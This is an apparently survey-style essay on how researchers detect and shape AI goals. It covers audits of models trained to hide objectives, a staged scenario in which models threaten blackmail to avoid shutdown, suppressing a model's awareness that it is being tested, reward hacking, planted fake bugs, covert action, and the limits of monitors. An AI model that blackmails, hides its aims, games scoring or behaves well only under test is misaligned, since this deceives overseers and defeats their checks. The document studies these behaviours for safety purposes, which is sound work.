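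This works only for alternative explanations that someone has thought of and can separate by experiment. Nobody would have made the wall permeable without suspecting that it might matter. If a model recognises tests, the right experiment is a test that the model mistakes for real use, which is harder to build the better the model is at recognising tests. Researchers with access to the activations can also try to suppress the recognition.

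Varying the training can change which goal an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in it. An agent may not need rewards in the new situations, since *CoinRun* (2023) describes one that learned to go for the coin after further experience of the changed levels without reward information.

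Training history also makes some accounts more likely, even when they all fit the agent's behaviour. Someone who knew that the coin had always been on the right during training would suspect a preference for going right before running any test. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to learn or provide more frequent feedback, which fits the agent that collected keys. Brown and Young use latent policy gradients to turn this kind of reasoning into numerical forecasts for maze agents.

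Knowing what training rewarded is least useful for predicting how a model will behave outside training and testing, where people most need predictions. If a model could recognise every training situation as training or testing, behaving well only in those situations would have been rewarded as much as behaving well everywhere. A forecaster could not tell from the rewards alone which of the two the network had learned.

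### Recovering an agent's model of the world

Some parts of an agent's cognition can be recovered from its choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a world model, defined as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Each agent chooses actions to achieve a given goal. A goal can be a sequence of steps, and the number of steps is its depth, n. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance for that goal.

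Suppose that an invented robot pushes a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.3. An experimenter who can see only the robot's choices can estimate what its behaviour implies about the door:

1. Pick a number of attempts N and a threshold k.
2. Offer the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and then push the door N times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a red button and then push the door N times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times.
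3. Note which button it presses.
4. Raise k until the robot switches from red to green, and estimate the probability as (k − ½)/N.

The robot can't control whether the door opens, so choosing a button is in effect betting on the number of openings. With ten attempts, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 attempts, it switches at k = 30, which gives 0.295.

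If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices determine an estimate with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1. If the robot makes no mistakes, the bound on the estimate's error for the door is 0.145 with ten attempts and 0.046 with 100. If it achieves goals only half as often as the best possible agent, the bound for 100 attempts rises to 0.065. The estimate can therefore be good even for a mediocre agent, as long as the agent can handle long goals.

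The theorem by Richens and colleagues covers any architecture and training method. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can get from any state to any other and observe the whole state, and that the agent does not choose at random. Long goals are essential because, as they prove, an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, which is compatible with any probability for a given transition.

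Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With the longest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the procedure seems to tolerate some incompetence. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit world model. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from an agent's choices, but it is weaker evidence about networks not designed to have one.

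Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, and it may observe only part of its situation. The price is a larger error and a requirement that δ be below ½, since an agent that always tossed a coin between the two buttons could achieve half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing. With L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the bound becomes

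|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For the door, with 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, this gives 0.081, compared with 0.051 from the original theorem. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two acceptable sequences of events, are enough for agents that don't randomise.

The extension to partial observation is less impressive than it sounds, as Cifuentes points out. The goals refer to the true state of the world, which the agent may never observe, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to its observations, the agent would not need to know the underlying world. The proof also relies on the agent having no time pressure, because it can succeed by wandering at random until it reaches the right state. A penalty for delay might make the result false.

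### Why beliefs do not reveal wants

In the procedure of Richens and colleagues, the experimenter supplies the goal. They describe three related problems: planning finds a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method finds a world model from a policy and a goal. Their method can't also find the goal, because the experimenter can infer the robot's belief about the door from its choice of button only if the robot is trying to win the bet. If the robot wanted to lose, it would switch in the opposite direction, and an experimenter who thought it wanted to win would infer the opposite belief.

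Suppose a capable AI agent follows instructions in tests but pursues its own aim elsewhere. It could answer every query competently, and the experimenter would recover an excellent model of the world from its answers. But the experimenter couldn't tell from that model what the agent does when nobody gives it a goal.

The method also recovers only some of what an agent believes. It finds how the world actually works, to within the error bound, because a competent agent must act as if it knew this. If Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent is good at achieving goals according to its own model, they can recover that model, even if it is mistaken. But this gives them only the agent's beliefs about what actions lead to. Neither theorem recovers its beliefs about its present situation, such as whether someone is testing it right now. An agent that knows a great deal but plans badly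 may also reveal little through its choices, though a probe might still find what it knows.

### What an outsider can pin down

The cognitive constructs that are easiest to identify from behaviour are those defined by choices, such as Brown and Young's preference scores for maze agents. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof does not undermine these scores, because they describe only the choices and not what produces them. Beliefs about the effects of actions can also be identified from behaviour if the agent is competent over many steps and adopts the goals it is given.

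Inferring goals in a stronger sense requires an assumption about the agent's rationality. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, which Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, showed that an observer who watches a perfectly rational agent in a rich enough range of environments can work out its reward function, apart from details such as scale that don't affect its choices. Trained systems are not perfectly rational, but a rough version of this approach worked for the CoinRun agent, whose competence was obvious and whose levels were easy to change.

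Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour can't settle whether it has a goal or follows an elaborate rule that imitates one. This makes no difference to forecasts for a system that stays the same. Behaviour in tests also can't reveal a goal that affects a model's actions only when it believes nobody is testing it, if the model can reliably tell. Whether a model has such a goal can determine whether it is safe to release, and an outsider's best remaining evidence is how the model was trained.

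## What reading internal representations adds

Someone with access to a model's activations can look for activity that seems to represent being tested, suppress it and see what the model then does. This takes time and skill, so its value depends on how much it adds to what the same person could learn from the model's behaviour and training.

### The dispute over interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks developers have to learn to read their models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model is deceptive, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He wants a "brain scan" that is very likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, and bet that one would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability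 to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but was still far from this goal. Its researchers had found over 30 million features, or patterns of activity that match a recognisable concept, in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, considers interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. People already control companies and software without fully understanding them, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. He also suspects that the concepts inside AI systems are too messy for a description simple enough to follow to reach the sort of 99.999% reliability that safety needs. He would still use interpretability to check, for example, which of two training methods leads to more deception. A rough measure may be enough for that, because an error that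 affects both models equally does not change which one is more deceptive by that measure.

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that most interpretability researchers work at too fine a level of detail. They point out that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can hold in mind. A short explanation would leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are. They also list methods that disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of units involved in one task in a 70-billion-weight model, and those units did worse when the format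 of the task changed slightly.

This record counts heavily against explanations built from single neurons and circuits. But Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which is also a white-box method because it finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. They disagree with Amodei more about how to read a model's internals than about whether to read them.

Some interpretability researchers doubt that any method, black-box or white-box, will give near-certainty about a very capable system. A search for deception inside a model may miss it, so finding none does not prove that there is none. But an imperfect method is still useful if it fails in different cases from the others. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad behaviour and their misses are independent, they both miss only 1%, but if they miss the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing. On this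 view, the value of interpretability depends on what it catches that simpler methods miss, and researchers can measure that.

### Audits with and without internal access

In 2025, Anthropic had four human teams audit a model. Its researchers had trained the model to believe that the programs scoring its answers had certain biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, and to exploit these biases while hiding that it was doing so. Three teams found the hidden objective, and Amodei reports that some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Four teams are too few to measure how much the tools contributed, and people who know the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

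Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided this problem by using an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The training used either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them good answers alone or by also penalising confessions. Adding the penalty worked better. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

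The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
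| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model supplying varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same kind of help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with the same kind of help | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the same three black-box tools did no better than chat. The investigator often didn't use them or used them badly, so the gain came largely from trying many varied prompts.

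The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. For models with the stronger training, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. Steering towards honesty did the most damage, because the steered models often produced false confessions that misled the investigator.

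Some of the white-box tools found good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features, found a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. With another model, the same tool helped the investigator notice a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 with chat alone, but two of the black-box tools helped it do so in 15 of 16.

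These results favour black-box methods, though less strongly than the averages suggest. Having the models continue plain text worked best on those trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, probably because it led them to reproduce their training documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training is closest to how a future model might come to hide something.

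Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer internal traces than problems that arise naturally and more diffusely, so white-box tools might do worse on those problems. But a stronger investigator might make better use of the tools. They cite another exercise, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

The hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* also suited black-box methods because the right prompt would bring out each of them. Prompting may not work as well on a model that behaves well because it recognises a test.

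### Removing a model's recognition of a test

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied such a case with a new method called the Jacobian lens. In a language model, the activations at the last layer determine the next token. If someone slightly changes the activations h at an earlier layer, the final activations change roughly in proportion. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how much each final activation responds to each earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over a thousand prompts, including the effects on later positions in the text:

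J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

They then gave every token in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the table the model uses to turn final activations into token scores, and softmax makes the scores positive and add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are those the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts. A word can therefore score highly even when the model is not about to say it. Each word also corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so a researcher can suppress the word by removing the part of the activations along that direction.

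Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) applies the lens to a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The paper reports that earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this situation. Sonnet 4.5 did not do so in any of 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the prompt. But while the model was still reading the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as well as "leverage" and "threat".

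Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words. The model's written reasoning described the situation as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%).

If a black-box tester had seen no blackmail in 180 runs and assumed the runs were independent, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that the rate of blackmail was below about 1.7%. That would have been a fair estimate for a model that suspected it was being tested, but the rate was at least four times as high once the researchers suppressed that suspicion. More runs of the same test would not have revealed this, though a more convincing scenario might have.

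The 7% does not estimate how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use, because the scenario is extreme and suppressing these words may have affected the model's judgement in other ways. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Recognising the test therefore explains some, but not most, of its good behaviour.

### Traces of misalignment on ordinary prompts

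Reading internal representations has also helped explain emergent misalignment. The experiment on persona-related directions traced it to representations the model already had. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of misalignment in a model that had already become broadly misaligned.

The model first learned from documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. Reinforcement learning on programming then taught it to cheat often, and it began to misbehave in other ways. Further safety training made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned as a coding agent. The researchers gave the model 40 ordinary programming requests at each stage of training and counted how often words such as "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" were among the lens's top ten words at the start of each answer.

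An unaltered model showed almost none of these words. They were common after training on the documents, became more so after reinforcement learning, and declined only partly after safety training. They did not appear on prompts unrelated to programming. The lens therefore showed warning signs on harmless programming requests, the area where the model was still misaligned, even though its behaviour in chat looked fine.

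Words such as "fraud" became more common in the activations as the model learned to cheat and less common after safety training. This suggests that they reflected more than the topic of the documents, which might have put "fraud" there even if the model had no intention to cheat.

The researchers also examined the model from Anthropic's 2025 audit. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden objective. This would have been a valuable clue for the audit teams. But in both experiments, the researchers knew what the training had put into the model and which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

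### Why internals do not interpret themselves

Even a clear reading of a concept doesn't show how the model is using it. The lens showed "fake" when Sonnet 4.5 suspected that the blackmail scenario was staged. It also showed "fake" when another Claude model correctly identified some search results as fabricated, and when a third couldn't find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. An alarm that went off whenever "fake" appeared would flag both the fraud and the models that were right to be suspicious.

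The difficulty extends beyond this lens. Deceiving someone normally involves believing one thing, conveying something else and wanting the person to accept it. Deception is therefore a relation between an agent's beliefs, words and aims, and different mechanisms could produce it. A probe trained on one kind of lie may learn a pattern that accompanies those lies, such as one for invented facts, and miss lies that work differently.

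Sometimes even complete knowledge of the mechanism would not settle whether a model deceived someone. In one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 received a wrong value from a software tool, replaced it with the correct one and did not mention the change. The lens showed "hiding" before the wrong value had arrived and "secret" just afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the model's instructions, which presented its tool use as private. Whether the model deceived the user depends on what the user expected to be told, which is not a fact about the model's activations.

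A word's appearance in the lens doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" about as often when the model had to continue the passage as when it had to name the language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed the language the model named, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

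A strong internal signal does not always lead to the corresponding behaviour. The researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it disliked, such as low food costs over animal welfare. "BUT" then appeared prominently in the lens, as if the model were about to object, but in 88% of cases the model still argued for the option. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage" and "murder", yet the unaltered model never attempted blackmail.

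Labels for internal patterns therefore need support from behaviour. The Jacobian lens provides some, because it defines each direction by its average effect on the model's output. The swaps and suppressions provide more, because they show whether changing a pattern changes the output as expected. A label also has to remain accurate in new situations. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. When researchers tried another dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to a different kind.

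Reading the internals still adds information, because the behaviour that gives a label its meaning can come from different situations than the one a forecaster cares about. Researchers can learn what the direction for "fictional" does from thousands of ordinary texts, then use it in the blackmail scenario, where they could not tell from the model's actions alone how much those actions depended on its suspicion that the scenario was fictional.

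### The global workspace theory inside a model

Gurnee and colleagues based their study on global workspace theory, a theory of how the human brain makes information available for speech and deliberate thought. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A few items at a time enter a small shared workspace, which broadcasts them to the rest of the brain. The researchers asked whether anything in a language model plays the same role as this workspace. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

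Their candidate for the workspace is the J-space, which consists of combinations of a few of the lens's word directions, typically no more than 25. They tested the J-space for five properties that the theory associates with the workspace.

| Property | Test on a Claude model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its contents can be put into words | Swap the item the model has silently chosen, such as a sport, for another | The new item entered the model's top five answers in 88% of trials |
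| Its contents respond to instructions | Ask the model to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" became the lens's top word, while target words almost never appeared without such an instruction |
| Reasoning uses it | Swap "spider" for "ant" when asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has | The answer changed from 8 to 6, and similar swaps worked in 70% of trials |
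| Many processes can use the same item | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about its capital, language and continent | All three answers changed, and similar swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials |
| Routine processing does not need it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" in questions about a Spanish passage | The model named the wrong language but continued the passage in Spanish |

The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that their contents can be put into words. The method did not guarantee the other four properties. The researchers also split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item in the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part.

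Suppressing the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, had little effect on how well Sonnet 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions or judged the sentiment of a text. At the heaviest setting, the model failed almost completely at questions that need an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally. This supports the idea that models depend more on a chain of thought when a problem requires more computation.

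One test did not rely on the lens. The theory predicts that an ambiguous input will settle on one interpretation when it enters the workspace. The researchers fed the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. They switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed in layers from a little over a third of the way through the model, where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content.

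The match with the theory is incomplete. The brain's workspace depends on signals travelling back and forth between regions, while a language model only passes information forward through its layers as it produces each token. The researchers also did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processes. Swapping countries worked much more often than swapping numbers, possibly because the lens has no direction that matches well how the model represents small numbers.

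The tests were not fully independent of the theory either. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, much of the work was inspired by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux's model of the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that Anthropic's report changed partly in response. Their questions may well have made the tests more demanding, but the agreement between theory and results is less impressive than if all the predictions had been published beforehand.

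The theory's prediction that automatic tasks bypass the workspace could also become circular. Gurnee and colleagues found that it isn't always obvious which tasks are automatic, and suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space. The prediction could then never fail. To make it testable, someone has to classify the tasks before testing them, which seems easy for continuing a Spanish passage but hard for much of what people use models for.

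### What the workspace theory predicts about behaviour

If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this surprising prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Researchers stopped tasks partway through, at random points, and added a question asking the model to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do next. They then trained the model to answer with a reflection based on principles Anthropic had written for it. The training rewarded only the text of the reflection, not the model's behaviour in the task. In later tests, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it did not write any reflections.

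In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 meant admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting the bug as real. In another test, the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

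The persona selection model would also predict an improvement, since a character who reflects honestly when asked is probably honest at other times. It does not predict how the improvement would work inside the model. After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared in the lens while the model read the task. Suppressing such words raised the trained model's score on the planted bug from 0.07 back to 0.22, but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. This is good evidence that the training worked largely through concepts the model could have put into words. On the second test, suppression raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so the evidence there is weaker.

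The theory also suggests where reading a model is likely to fail. A model that works out a new plan to deceive someone probably has to combine several ideas, which should bring them into the J-space. But a bad behaviour that the model has practised thousands of times in training might run automatically, without using the J-space, so the lens would not show it. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and say they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. A forecaster can use the theory to decide which behaviours a monitor is more likely to miss, but needs access to the model to find out whether the monitor misses a particular one.

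## Shaping what a system learns, or detecting what went wrong

A developer who doubts that monitors will catch every bad behaviour can instead try to train a model that has no inclination to behave badly. Deep shaping means changing the goals and beliefs a system learns in training, so that good behaviour carries over to untested situations.

Suppose a model flatters its users. Training only its outputs means penalizing flattering answers in the training conversations, regardless of why the model gives them. Filtering its outputs means using a second program to block flattering answers without changing the model. Detection means finding out that the model flatters people, by testing it or reading its activations. Deep shaping would make the model care whether a user's plan is good, so that it also points out problems in conversations unlike any in its training.

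Output training and deep shaping can use the same procedure. Both change weights by gradient descent, and training on examples of honest answers may well make a model more honest in general. They differ in what the model learns, and finding that out requires examining its internals or testing its behaviour in new situations, not just knowing the training method.

### The argument for shaping

Detectors miss some faults, and when they do find one, someone still has to repair the model. A very capable system may also learn to defeat its developers' detectors. Some people therefore conclude that developers have to get the cognition right in the first place.

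The online essay *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* adds an argument against training only outputs. A system smart enough to work out what its trainers want to see will produce it whatever its motives, so rewarding good outputs does not select for good motives. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the system is scheming. They note that networks that do equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere, and they therefore want a science of how data shapes a network's internal structure.

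Every part of the case for shaping is open to dispute. Detectors miss faults, but shaping can fail too, and developers can use several detectors on one model. Detection can also guide repairs. A commenter on the essay describes how a developer could monitor an internal measure of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task). When the measure rises, the developer stops training, finds the tasks the model has learned to cheat on, fixes those tasks, and resumes training from a point before the rise. The model might still learn to cheat undetected, but training never rewards it for a low reading.

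A system capable enough to defeat a detector might also defeat shaping. A model that recognises it is in training could pretend to have the intended values in order to protect the ones it has. This is a reason to shape a model early, before it can pretend or has much to protect, but it doesn't make detection less useful.

The most serious objection to relying on shaping is that without detection, nobody knows whether it worked. The evidence for success comes from tests, and a test is much weaker evidence if the model has trained on something similar. A developer who relies on shaping therefore needs at least one good detector that was not used in training.

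### Barak's case for detection

Barak goes further in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, arguing that detection matters more than prevention where the danger is greatest. He recalls a colleague's remark that burglars stay away from a house because of its alarm, not its lock. If a model refuses to help someone determined to build a biological weapon, they will look for other sources, so someone else has to notice and stop them.

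Refusing a biology question also denies an answer to people with good reasons for asking, even if they make up 90% of those who ask. A monitor can flag the question without making the answer worse, so developers can make it more sensitive. An attacker needs only one success to get past refusals but must avoid detection on every attempt. If each query has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, 100 queries have an 87% chance of raising at least one.

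This argument mainly concerns people who misuse a model, and it applies only partly to a model's own aims. Copies of a model share weights, so a monitor that misses a behaviour in one copy will probably miss it in others, and the chances of detection do not add up in the same way. But for the same reason, catching one copy provides evidence about all of them. The police can arrest a would-be poisoner, whereas a developer who catches a model scheming still has to retrain or withdraw it.

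### Alignment pretraining

The persona selection model suggests a way to shape a language model without examining its internals. If a language model learns its characters from text, and much of the text about AI describes machines that deceive people, then a language model playing an AI assistant may deceive people too. Developers could make this less likely by changing the training text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they added documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly, which made up about 1% of the text. For another model, they removed most discussion of AI.

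They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either make it follow its developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The extra documents covered scenarios similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
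|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the most informative result, because the models' training data included no documents written for those questions. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, while the filtered text hardly mentions such choices.

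All the models then had the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding about a tenth as many documents at the end of pre-training worked almost as well as adding the full number throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

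After post-training, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the model that had read ordinary text, which doesn't fit the simple theory. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, some of the benefit may come from making a model familiar with the choice between good and bad behaviour, and less from giving it a good example to follow.

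The models were also too small for realistic tests of agents using tools over many steps, and the researchers did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment either.

### Teaching reasons

Anthropic has applied similar methods to its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used staged scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much such data, it fell to about 1%.

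This experiment separates deep shaping from output training unusually well, because the assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples and the main difference was how it explained itself. The explanations were part of the visible answers, so the researchers were still training outputs, but the model learned more from them than which action to take.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. These differ considerably from the tests, in which the assistant itself faces the temptation and can act on it. Training on them produced about the same improvement with 3 million tokens, a twenty-eighth of the data. Most of the benefit depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

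In another experiment, training on texts about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements from their methods lasted through reinforcement learning, during which the models' behaviour improved further.

### When the test becomes part of the training

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios like those in a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits. They consider this risky because it hides a problem without doing much to solve it.

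Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In one staged scenario, it avoided blackmail partly because it suspected the scenario was fictional. Training on similar scenarios may help explain both the suspicion and the lack of blackmail, although nobody has tested this directly.

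In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, faced a similar difficulty when they worked together to train models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the people they worked for. After the training, the models acted covertly less often in tests. But evaluation awareness confounds this result, because the same improvement could come from a model losing the inclination to deceive or getting better at recognising tests.

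### How easily later training undoes shaping

Training on documents between pre-training and post-training is known as alignment midtraining. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on which specification of good behaviour the earlier documents described. The documents can therefore influence which values a model learns when the fine-tuning examples are consistent with more than one set.

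*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this effect is. Its models assigned trading crews to voyages in an invented world. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that calls for sharing work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions price. Another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crews. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict.

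With GLM-4.5-Air, an open model of about 110 billion weights, the documents worked as intended. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it in 90% of cases, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crews in 92%. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the first model followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the second chose the cheapest crews in only 46%.

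This is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well. Only the 2% gave evidence about which motive to adopt, and all of them favoured the same one. The result is still worrying, because the post-training of a commercial model is likely to include some examples that reward the wrong thing. In a mixture where 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, both midtrained motives also weakened.

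The change was also hard to notice in conversation. The model now mostly chose the cheapest crews, but it could recall the charter as well as before and endorsed it about as often. A developer who checked the shaping by asking the model about its values would have found nothing wrong.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about. Their fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraring raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The improvement shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying these two rules. This is a problem for deep shaping, which has to work for behaviour that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

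The effect of midtraining also depended on the kind of post-training. In another model, midtraining raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points when post-training used supervised examples that followed the charter, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

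These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's report that its improvements survived reinforcement learning. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also found that the effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning, without clear improvements on more realistic tests. Anthropic's improvements may have lasted because its later training included conversations and tasks meant to encourage the same values as its documents. Baines and colleagues used a simplified pipeline, mostly with one run per condition, and they expect leading developers to have better methods. The public evidence supports midtraining as an addition to good post-training, but not as protection against mistakes in post-training.

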